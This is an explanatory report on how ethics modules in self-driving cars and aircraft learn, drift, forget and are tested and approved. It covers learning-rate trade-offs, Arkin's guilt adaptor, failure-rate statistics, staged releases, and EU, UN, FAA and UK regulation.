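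Chaput and colleagues accept that their results may depend on the energy grid, the only setting they tested. Their reason for keeping the learning rate above zero applies equally to a car, as does the practical advantage that an inspector can look up a situation in the table and compare the nine actions. But they described each building's situation with 11 numbers, whereas EthicAR tracks up to twelve road users, which would take 48 numbers at four per user. With only 144 points to cover every traffic situation, a cyclist one metre away and a cyclist two metres away might well share a row.

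### Speed against stability

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far each new observation moves an estimate. If a norm changes suddenly and $\alpha$ stays constant, the share of the change that the estimate has covered after $n$ updates is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

The estimate never settles completely, because it keeps reacting to chance variation. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate goes on varying with a standard deviation of

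$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

| Learning rate | Updates to cover 95% of a change | Noise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 3 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | about 28 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | about 298 | 0.07 |

QSOM used a learning rate of 0.6 for its table, which suits a simulation where observations are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. By contrast, the learning rate of an estimate that weights all past observations equally keeps shrinking. After 10,000 observations under the old norm, such an estimate would need another 190,000 under the new one to cover 95 per cent of the change.

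The noise can reverse the ranking of two actions that are close in value. In the original cyclist example, waiting scores 1.3 points higher than squeezing past. Suppose the outcome of a single pass varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors in the two estimates are independent. With a learning rate of 0.1, chance would make squeezing past appear better about one time in five. With a rate of 0.01, this would happen about one time in 200, but the car would need ten times as many observations to adjust to a real change.

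A single car rarely encounters events from which it could learn much about ethics. If it overtakes a cyclist in heavy traffic once a week, 28 updates take about half a year and 298 take nearly six years. Collisions are far rarer. A car that drives 15,000 kilometres a year and has one collision every 500,000 kilometres would take over 900 years to have 28. No learning rate lets a car learn both quickly and steadily from so little evidence, so it has to learn from close calls, simulation or other cars.

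### Guilt that can only rise

Some software avoids the problem of noisy learning by allowing changes in only one direction. Arkin and Ulam's *An ethical adaptor* (2009) presents a prototype that uses simulated guilt to change a military robot's behaviour during a mission. The adaptor responds after an action turns out worse than expected, whereas Arkin's ethical governor blocks unethical actions beforehand.

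Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its own earlier estimate. If the damage was worse by more than a set margin, the software adds

$$\text{guilt} = a\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k \beta_k + \tau - \theta\Big)$$

where each $\beta_k$ is the amount of one kind of harm and $\sigma_k$ is its weight. The operator's own criticism enters through $\tau$, and $\theta$ is a threshold set for each robot. The factor $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important. "Guilt" is only the name of this number, and Arkin and colleagues say plainly that the robot doesn't feel anything.

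In their simulated test, an unmanned rotorcraft bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, so the added guilt is

$$0.75\,(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

The two deaths contribute 2 points inside the bracket. The other 75 are for underestimating the deaths and the damage to the building. The total passes the threshold for bombs, so the software disables them. The rotorcraft then attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the software disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, and the test shows only that the mechanism runs.

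The weights make the adaptor respond mainly to outcomes the robot did not predict. If the robot had correctly predicted twenty civilian deaths, comparing the prediction with the outcome would have added no guilt. That is disturbing as a model of guilt, but unexpected outcomes are a useful warning that the software's predictions are wrong.

A car could use the same mechanism by adding to its minimum clearance whenever a pass is closer than it predicted. Only a person could reduce the clearance, so the car could not drift towards taking more risk. It also would not need to experiment. But false alarms would accumulate. If one a month added 5 centimetres, the minimum clearance would grow by 1.2 metres in two years, and the car might never overtake anyone. Growing restrictions could also make a car stop in a live lane, and an aircraft has to choose some manoeuvre, whereas a robot can stop firing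 without endangering bystanders.

The adaptor also can't adjust to a norm that becomes more permissive, such as a new rule that lets cars cross a double line to give cyclists more room. People have to make that change. This is sensible for safety margins, because the vehicle can respond to a warning immediately and a person has to approve any increase in risk.

### Forgetting old cases and failing to learn new ones

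Retraining a decision module on new cases after deployment may overwrite what it learned from old ones, because a neural network stores different lessons in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *H2C* (2025) describes the problem in networks that predict the paths of other vehicles, which may become significantly worse at earlier scenarios as they adapt to new ones. Recent driving can look fine while this happens, so the manufacturer has to keep the old test scenarios and rerun them after every update.

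Even a small revision to the rules may cause substantial forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's dissertation written in 2023, Graham (2026) trained Q-learning agents to find short routes through a network, gave them a second task and measured how well they still did the first. The amount of forgetting varied widely, and there was no significant evidence that it depended on task similarity alone. These were small puzzles, so the results provide little direct evidence about cars, but a manufacturer shouldn't skip the old tests just because a change looks minor.

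The usual remedy is to keep old examples and mix them into new training. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, tried this on a small physical race car. They trained it on four tracks and then let it adapt to a fifth, which had 30 to 39 per cent less grip. After 15 minutes its average lap took 10.44 seconds, against 10.97 for the best conventional controller. The car started the fifth track with 5,000 stored steps from its earlier driving. When they started it with an empty memory instead, its performance dropped severely after a few moments and it drove as it had early in training.

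Choosing which examples to keep is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. The race car's memory held up to 200,000 steps, or less than three hours of driving at 20 steps per second. If a road car had the same limit and kept only the latest steps, it would lose its record of a child running into the road after less than three more hours of driving. EthicAR's method of replaying dangerous moments more often would not help once the software had deleted them. Siegert and colleagues kept the most varied runs instead of the most recent ones, but those aren't necessarily the most morally important.

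A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps, changing the friction of the ground every 20 million. With standard training, the robot did very well at first but eventually collapsed, ending with an average score below zero. The researchers' method regularly pulls the least useful parts of the network back towards their starting values. It was the only method tested that avoided collapse, defined as a lasting drop of at least 8,000 points, in all 15 runs. With a threshold of 10,000 points, two other methods also avoided collapse in every run.

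The failure came late, which is worrying for a vehicle because a manufacturer might see a module adapt well to ten changes and conclude that it would adapt to the next ten. One warning sign was the share of nearly inactive units in the network, which rose steadily under standard training and then faster after about 200 to 300 million steps, when performance began to fall. Engineers could monitor that share in a vehicle, although a network with few inactive units can still learn the wrong ethical rules.

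### Drift

Drift is harder to notice than forgetting because each step can look harmless. In the example of the cargo drone beside the hillside, feedback from operators, who dislike losing drones, might raise the weight on the drone's loss by 2 per cent a month. After 41 months the weight would have risen from 20 to more than 44.4, and the drone would start to save itself instead of avoiding the light aircraft. A check that rejected any monthly change above 5 per cent would have approved every update.

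To catch drift, the manufacturer has to run each new version and the one people originally approved, not just the previous one, on a fixed set of dilemmas and look for decisions that have flipped. If the module is a neural network whose weights people can't interpret, the flipped decisions may be the only visible sign of drift.

### People who shape the feedback

The people around a vehicle also adapt to it. If pedestrians learn that a car always stops, more of them will step out in front of it, which Geisslinger and colleagues wanted their responsibility principle to discourage. A car with an updating module then learns from these interruptions. They make waiting less rewarding, just as the longer wait behind the cyclist did, so the car may learn to drive on instead of stopping. If its training emphasises a limit on risk, the extra close calls may make it even more cautious, which encourages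 more people to step out.

A manufacturer could detect this by comparing how often people cut in front of its cars and in front of ordinary cars on the same streets. It could also freeze the module in some of its cars. If people treat those cars differently from the updated ones, the updates are probably part of the reason.

Other people may try to change the module on purpose. Suppose 1,000 people rate a pass in one month and 600 of them say the car should have left more room. Adding 201 false ratings that disagree would turn that majority into a minority. A burst of similar ratings from new accounts would be suspicious, and so would a growing gap between public ratings and those of a panel that the manufacturer recruits.

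Honest feedback can be as misleading as manipulated feedback. A ride-hailing company can easily ask its passengers whether the trip was comfortable and quick, but it has no similar way to hear from cyclists. If only passengers give ratings, the module will learn what passengers like. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) makes the related point that lifelong learning for driving policies in general needs both a reliable source of corrections and protection against forgetting.

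### Experiments on other people

An agent that keeps exploring keeps doing things that it currently rates as worse. QSOM chooses among actions with a Boltzmann distribution, whose standard form is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the "temperature", and a higher value makes the choice more random. With QSOM's temperature of 0.4 and the original values of 7.3 for waiting and 6 for squeezing past, a car would squeeze past about one cyclist in 26, no matter how well it had learned that waiting was better. It would practically never pull out into oncoming traffic, which scores about −10, as long as that estimate stays accurate.

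Trial-and-error learning on public roads puts cyclists at risk without their consent. Siegert and colleagues trained their race car without a simulator, and it could drive itself only while a person held down a button. Releasing the button reduced the car's reward, so the operator's interventions also served as feedback. After a few minutes, the operator rarely had to intervene. But the track had no pedestrians or cyclists, and requiring an attentive operator in every driverless car would defeat the purpose of making it driverless.

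The safest option is to let the module explore only in simulation. Alternatively, a supervisor like the one designed by Neufeld and colleagues could limit its exploration to actions that current norms allow. The module could then never learn by itself that a forbidden action had become acceptable. This would make it less adaptable, but the loss is small if people are supposed to make such decisions anyway.

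### One car or the whole fleet

If every vehicle learns separately, each can adapt to local customs and traffic. But each has very little evidence, so its estimates vary by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the earlier assumptions, roughly 21,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000 would at any given moment rank squeezing past a cyclist above waiting. A cyclist could be safe near one car and in danger near another of the same model, and testing either car would reveal little about the other.

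If a manufacturer pooled data from the same 100,000 cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year with one collision per 500,000 kilometres, it would have data on 3,000 collisions a year. It would collect 28 in about three and a half days and 298 in about five weeks. The fleet can therefore use the slower, steadier learning rate and still respond faster than any single car.

The manufacturer can train a new module on this data, compare it with the approved version, and release it to every car under a version number. If something goes wrong, it can restore the previous version. Each release is frozen, and someone has to approve every change. Researchers are starting to build tools for this, such as *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for continual updates of learned driving planners.

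A mistake in an update can reach every car at once. Manufacturers can reduce that danger by sending the update to a few cars first, but rare harms take time to show. Suppose 1,000 cars receive a version that doubles the collision rate. In the first month, they would have about five collisions instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counts of close passes and hard braking would give an earlier warning, if they do predict collisions.

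Fleet-wide versions also make it harder to accommodate local differences, although a manufacturer can release different settings for different regions. A reasonable compromise is to let each car learn physical facts, such as how long it takes to stop on tonight's ice, while the fleet version fixes how much risk the car may impose on others. The separation isn't perfect, since the car squeezed past the cyclist after learning only that traffic queues were longer. A fixed minimum clearance would have prevented that, but the fixed penalty didn't.

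There is a strong case for releasing most ethical updates as new software versions instead of letting each car learn on its own. Pooled data arrives so quickly that learning inside each car saves little time, and most of the delay comes from testing the change and deciding whether to accept it. Any legal limits on altering an approved vehicle are a further reason.

### Stable dispositions that people can revise

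In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) draw on virtue ethics, which judges character more than single acts. They want agents to learn dispositions, meaning fairly stable habits that last when incentives or circumstances change, and they want people to be able to revise those habits as norms evolve.

One of their tools is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which other researchers had proposed earlier. The designer writes a "virtue prior" $\pi_0$, which gives the probability that a virtuous agent would take each action. Training then maximises

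$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the reward and $L$ is the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those in the prior. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the prior holds the policy in place. In an earlier experiment, based on the border-control game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the honest action more often as $\lambda$ increased.

Suppose the prior says that a car behind a cyclist should wait 95 per cent of the time, and consider only the choice between waiting and squeezing past. If squeezing past earns $\Delta$ more points, the best probability of waiting is

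$$p = 0.95 - \frac{\Delta}{2\lambda}$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. In the busier city, squeezing past was ahead by about 0.1 points. An ordinary policy would therefore always squeeze past, but with $\lambda = 1$ this one would still wait 90 per cent of the time. The habit survives a small change in circumstances.

The car's tendency to wait doesn't survive a large change in the rewards. If someone also cuts the penalty for a close pass from 4 to 2, squeezing past scores 2.1 points more than waiting, and the car stops waiting altogether. Keeping it waiting 90 per cent of the time would take a $\lambda$ of about 20. The designer is again choosing how much weight to give ethics against reward, and has to know in advance how strongly the reward could favour unethical behaviour. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that $\lambda$ and the prior are hard to choose for complex problems.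 They also ask whether such methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number again, and the formula for $J$ plainly does reduce it to one.

They would protect the learned habits more firmly with a proposed "orchestrator". In it, a guard first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that aims for the best outcome, depending on the situation, with a safe fallback. They suggest testing whether an agent's disposition lasts when the incentives are reversed or the other agents are replaced. An engineer could usefully test a car this way by doubling the reward for arriving early and measuring whether the car still leaves cyclists enough room. The paper is a roadmap with no experiments, and it lists how to build and revise the priors among the open problems.

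Describing an update as moral development also raises a philosophical objection. People who give up a moral view can usually offer a reason, such as an argument that persuaded them or a harm they hadn't noticed, and they can explain why the old view was wrong. A module's behaviour changes because somebody edited the prior or training adjusted some weights. On this view, human and machine moral change differ in kind, and a module said to have learned better values has only acquired different ones.

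People also pick up many of their morals by habit and imitation, as Ghasemi and Crowley's use of social learning assumes, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. But a person can later question a habit and reject it, and the formula for $J$ has no equivalent step. The objection matters most when a module updates itself from traffic or ratings, since there may then be no reason for the change. It matters much less when people debate a new prior, write down why they prefer it and release it as a new version, because the people have then made the moral change themselves and the module only has to carry it out reliably.

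## Testing the module and getting it approved

A manufacturer can test a new version of its ethics module in five steps. The manufacturer first states how the vehicle should behave, then builds scenarios, searches for rare failures, runs the module without giving it control, and gradually releases it to more vehicles. The later steps all depend on the first, which is the one people disagree about most.

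### Stating the required behaviour

Before an inspector can check that a car "treats cyclists ethically", the requirement has to be made measurable, for example as a gap of at least 1.5 metres when the car passes a cyclist. Someone still has to choose the distance and the exceptions. A single accuracy score can hide serious failures where experts dispute the right answer.

Suppose experts judge 100 scenarios, agree on 70 and split 60–40 on each of the other 30. The tester compares the module's choice in each scenario with that of one expert picked at random. A module that always sides with the majority matches the expert in all 70 agreed scenarios and, on average, 18 of the disputed ones, so the highest possible average score is 88. A module that gets every agreed scenario right but always takes the minority side in the disputed ones averages 82. A module that sides with the majority in the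 disputed scenarios but gets six agreed ones wrong also averages 82, even though it may hit people whom every expert would have braked for, rather than just following a defensible minority view.

The manufacturer should therefore report the two groups separately. For the disputed cases, a regulator or another accountable body can choose an answer and publish it. A test then shows whether the module follows that choice, but not whether the choice is right.

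Inspectors can also test for consistency, which requires much less agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, has two rules that suit such tests. When some risk to human life is unavoidable, the vehicle must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also must not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting those outside.

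To check the first rule, an inspector can set up an emergency with an old man on the left and a young man on the right, then swap them. If the car steers to the other side after the swap, age is affecting the decision. The inspector doesn't have to decide which man the car should have endangered. But under the same regulation, the vehicle should take the vulnerability of road users into account, so its decision is allowed to change when a cyclist replaces a driver, though presumably not when an 80-year-old replaces a 30-year-old.

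### What 75 clean scenarios prove

The EU regulation divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. For the cyclist, these might be an ordinary pass, one in which the cyclist falls, and one in which the car's camera stops working. The approval authority picks the combinations of speed, position and road layout, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the car for a known test. Simulation can supply only some of the evidence.

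The scenarios can't settle a trade-off that the requirements leave open. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle must keep "appropriate distances" from other road users and avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. The regulation doesn't specify how to weigh these requirements against each other, so the authority has to judge how long a car may hold up traffic to give a cyclist room.

Even with clear requirements, a clean set of results proves less than it seems to. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes such a run only 5 per cent likely:

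$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a module passes all n of its test scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. EthicAR's test set had 75 scenarios, so even a perfect result would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 4 per cent. At that rate, a car that passes one cyclist a week would make a bad pass about twice a year, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars would make 4,000 bad passes a week.

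The bound also assumes that the tester drew the scenarios at random from the traffic the car will meet. Repeating a scenario adds no evidence if the module is frozen and makes no random choices, because it will respond the same way. Small variations on a scenario add only a little. If 75 scenarios came from 15 junctions, five from each, and the module always passed or failed all five at a junction together, the tester would have only 15 trials and a bound of nearly 20 per cent.

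### Searching for rare failures

Some failures are too rare to find by simulating random scenarios. Suppose one cyclist in 10,000 swerves sharply during a pass, and the module handles one in ten of those swerves badly. On average, a tester would have to simulate 100,000 random passes to see one failure.

The tester can make the dangerous event more common and correct for this afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ on real roads and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

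$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If half the simulated cyclists swerve, 1,000 passes produce about 50 failures. The simulator has made swerves 5,000 times as common as they really are, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of one. The estimate is 50/(1,000 × 5,000), or one failure in 100,000 passes, from a hundredth of the simulation.

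The correction is only as accurate as the tester's estimate of how often cyclists swerve. The search also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. For example, if every simulated cyclist rides an upright bicycle, the tests won't show how the module responds to a recumbent one.

An automatic search also needs a program that can recognise a failure. Collisions are easy to recognise, but an unfair division of risk is not, and a search based on one moral theory may return thousands of "failures" that supporters of another theory would call correct. The tester can instead search for cases where a trivial change, such as moving a cyclist by 10 centimetres, reverses the decision. People can then review these cases. Some reversals will be reasonable, since any rule with a threshold must change its decision somewhere, but others will show that the module is responding to something irrelevant.

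### Running without control, then releasing in stages

Next, the manufacturer can install the module in cars on the road and record what it would do while a human or the approved version drives. This method, often called shadow mode, exposes the module to real sensors and real cyclists without putting anyone at risk. It also collects cases quickly. If 1,000 cars each pass a cyclist once a week, they collect 3,000 cases in three weeks.

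Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the module had been driving. If the driver overtakes the cyclist when the module would have waited, the recording continues with the cyclist behind the car, and nobody learns whether the module would have kept waiting until it was safe to pass or pulled out too early half a minute later. Other road users also react to what the car actually did, not to what the module would have done. When the module and the driver disagree, the recording doesn't show which was right, so reviewers have to decide, and they may be as divided as the experts in the first step.

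In a staged release, the module finally takes control, at first in a small number of cars. The table applies the 3/$n$ rule to cars that each pass one cyclist a week, assuming that no pass goes wrong.

| Evidence | Passes | Upper bound on bad passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios | 75 | 4% |
| 1,000 cars in shadow mode for three weeks | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 cars in control for a year | 5,200 | 0.06% |
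| 100,000 cars in control for three weeks | 300,000 | 0.001% |

The manufacturer gets the strongest bound only after the module is driving the whole fleet. Before each stage, the manufacturer should decide which results would make it stop, because it will be tempted to explain away the first bad result.

Some evidence supports using close calls as an early warning of crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission presentation on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At telling crashes from normal driving, the measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

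These measures don't show who bears the risk. A new version could reduce close calls overall while shifting some of them from passengers to cyclists, so the manufacturer has to count close calls separately for each kind of road user.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

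The 3/$n$ rule gives the lower end of that range. According to Fortune (2016), 32,028 people died on American roads in 2013 over about 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive about 280 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars that each covered 100,000 miles a year would need 28 years.

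Proving an improvement is harder still. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, it would take about 5 billion miles, or 500 years for the same test cars, to distinguish the difference from chance. Even then, the fleet would pass the test only about half the time.

In a statement quoted by Fortune, Paddock said that even ten million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 90 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet five times as deadly would still have a 59 per cent chance.

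An ethics module increases the test distances required, because part of its purpose is to decide how risk is distributed among different groups. If one road death in 50 were a cyclist's, showing that the module had not raised the death rate for cyclists would take 50 times as many miles, or about 14 billion. Commercial fleets have driven much further than the test fleets of 2016, but they did most of that driving with earlier versions of their software.

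### When old evidence still counts

Strictly speaking, the miles driven by one version of the software are evidence only about that version. They apply to an updated version only if the manufacturer can show that it behaves the same way in the situations that matter.

There is a simple way to set a limit on the damage. Let $d$ be the share of situations in which the two versions choose different actions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

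$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

Suppose the old version made 300,000 passes without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.001 per cent. The manufacturer replays the recordings through the new version and finds that it makes a different choice in 3,000 of them, or 1 per cent. The old evidence then shows only that the new version fails in no more than about 1 per cent of passes, a limit a thousand times weaker than the old one.

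But the manufacturer now knows where to look. If people review the 3,000 changed decisions and find none of them bad, the failure rate among changed decisions is below 0.1 per cent. That is 0.1 per cent of 1 per cent of all passes, so it adds only 0.001 per cent to the old bound. Reviewing 3,000 cases has nearly restored the evidence from 300,000. (The combined bound holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, because it relies on two separate 95 per cent bounds.)

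Replay has the same weakness as shadow mode, since the recordings contain only situations that the old version got into. A new version that waits more often will spend more time behind cyclists, and the old recordings may include little of that kind of driving. The manufacturer can simulate some of the missing situations.

This argument works only if there are two fixed versions to compare. If each car's module keeps changing, the version with the clean record may no longer exist by the time anyone analyses the record, and the next car may contain a different version. A small $d$ from one day to the next helps little, because small daily changes add up, as in the example of drift.

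### Aircraft: learned or learning

Aviation regulators make the same distinction between frozen and updating modules, under different names. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

Learned AI can go through a version of the ordinary process. The designer assures its safety before it flies, and the normal monitoring of aircraft in service then covers it. The designer may record data in flight, train a better version and install it, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA notes that this limits how often the designer can update the AI.

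A process that qualifies each version separately doesn't work for AI that keeps learning in operation, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. In its roadmap, the FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap therefore offers no established way to certify an aircraft module that rewrites its ethical rules in flight.

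Even a frozen neural network creates a problem for certification. Engineers normally trace each detailed software requirement back to a broader one, and eventually to the requirements for the whole aircraft. They cannot do this for a network with thousands of weights, because no one can say which requirement a given weight serves. This is a practical argument for giving the moral compass a printed table of weights. An inspector could trace the figure for the loss of a drone to a stated priority, even if they disagreed with that priority.

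Aircraft collision avoidance is also a precedent for using machine learning this way. According to the roadmap, engineers designed the logic of older systems scenario by scenario, while the latest standards use weighted risk models that came from machine learning.

The FAA wants designers to start where mistakes do the least harm, with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, or with small drones and experimental aircraft. A mistake in choosing where a cargo aircraft without power comes down could do far more harm. The roadmap also excludes the ethical use of AI, except where it affects safety, as when a pilot-health monitor works better for some ethnic groups than for others. A certificate on these terms would show that the module does what its designer intended, but not whether the designer had put the right value on a life.

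The FAA's roadmap is only a plan, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun formal rule-making. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Neither description fits an emergency module that decides alone whom to endanger. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to the different areas of aviation.

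### Where the EU's AI Act comes in

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act affects aircraft and cars mostly indirectly. The Commission must take the act's main requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes the rules for aviation and vehicle approval, but those requirements don't apply to aircraft and cars directly. Manufacturers therefore have to look for the detail in the rules for their own sector.

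One requirement that carries over is that developers of systems that keep learning have to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the inputs for its later learning. The car in the earlier example, which learns only from its passengers' ratings, would create such a loop because each update would attract the passengers who liked the last one.

Another provision of the act would help an updating module more, but it isn't among those that carry over. For high-risk systems that the act covers directly, a change after release doesn't require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it. Vehicle regulators could adopt the same idea but would have to write it into their own rules.

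### What a car needs today

The EU already has a procedure for driverless cars called type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The Commission's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. The regulation does not rule out learned software. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers have to show that any AI meets the safety requirements, reflects the state of the art and has been sufficiently validated. Authorities use industry standards as a guide, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

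The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to find and fix hazards. The certificate lasts at most three years. The car must record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, along with the software version running at the time, so an investigator can tell which version produced a given decision.

The regulation's safety standard could allow an automated fleet to injure more cyclists than human drivers do. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in comparable manual driving. Suppose human drivers in some area injure 100 occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and an automated fleet would injure 50 occupants and 22 cyclists. Total injuries would fall from 120 to 72, even though two more cyclists would be injured each year. The rule against valuing the lives of people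 outside the vehicle less than those of occupants applies to unavoidable dangers, and it isn't clear that it would cover a small extra risk spread over millions of ordinary occasions when a car passes a cyclist.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that driverless vehicles have relied on a scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. This cap has worked as a kind of staged release, and the regulation starts to lift it with automated parking, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. If 1,500 cars each drove 15,000 kilometres a year, they would cover 22.5 million kilometres (about 14 million miles). Human drivers would cause about 0.15 deaths over that distance, so a year at the cap would provide a lot of data on close calls but almost none on deaths.

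### The new United Nations rules

International rules will soon cover a wider range of driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted for UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first set of global rules for fully autonomous driving. A United Nations notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. After that, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one of these countries can sell it in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

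The United States, Canada and China are not in that agreement, and the forum adopted parallel rules for them and others under a second agreement. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA, is also updating its guidance on automated driving, but that guidance is voluntary. The agency will take comments until July 2027.

The new rules don't set a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they rely on a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A representative of Japan told the forum, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.)

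This suits an ethics module in one way, because a manufacturer can set out which answers experts dispute and why it chose the ones it did. But the quality of the check depends on who reads the argument. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group, warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. In January 2026 the group was still working on definitions and collecting use cases.

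Japan has raised a related concern about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to the final decision. Inspectors have trouble seeing how such a model makes decisions, reproducing what it did and finding the cause of an accident. The model also has no separate ethics module to examine.

### Updates on the road

In 2022, the UN's working party on automated vehicles discussed AI software that learns while in operation. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records the group's view that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if the software affects the vehicle's type approval. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that developers would have to freeze such software and test it first. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommended that AI updates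 not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification.

An authority should judge whether a change is significant by how it affects behaviour. In the cyclist example, cutting the penalty for a close pass from 4 to 2 changes one number in the software, but it makes the car squeeze past instead of waiting. The authority could measure the difference by replaying recordings through both versions.

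Some governments want to make updates easier. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage AI, including how they control changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, manufacturers would then not need a new approval for each model update. That seems sensible for repairs to a camera's software, but a manufacturer could follow every procedure and pass the audit while gradually reducing the room its cars leave for cyclists. If ethical weights are part of the model, regulators should exclude them from any such exemption or limit how far they can change. Thresholds for updates are listed for later work on the UN rules.

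The German Ethics Commission accepted in principle that systems may keep learning while in operation. Its rule 18 allows self-learning systems only if they make driving safer, meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle and do not undermine the commission's other rules. The commission also suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, which could support acceptance tests. Inspectors could then run the same disputed cases on every manufacturer's module. These are ethical guidelines, however, and following them does not get a manufacturer's vehicle approved for the road.

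The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on how well the vehicle drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. Either a learned or a hand-written module could meet that standard. A module that kept updating after authorisation would have to keep meeting it, and the amount of driving data needed would limit how quickly anyone could tell whether it did.

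### Designs that could pass now

A frozen ethics module has the clearest route to approval on European roads, for the kinds of service the EU regulation covers. The manufacturer would need published requirements, separate results for agreed and disputed scenarios, tests that swap people's personal characteristics to see whether the module's decision changes, physical tests witnessed by the authority, and a plan for monitoring close calls by type of road user. Hand-written limits, such as a minimum clearance, would make the case for approval easier because an inspector can check them directly. Any later version that changed certified behaviour would need fresh approval.

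The most promising candidate among aircraft is a small drone with simple runtime monitors and a regulator-approved table of fixed weights. Its designer would have to show that the weights work as intended and that the monitors contain failures. The FAA's account suggests that the necessary assurance methods don't yet exist for a large aircraft with a neural network that chooses where to crash.

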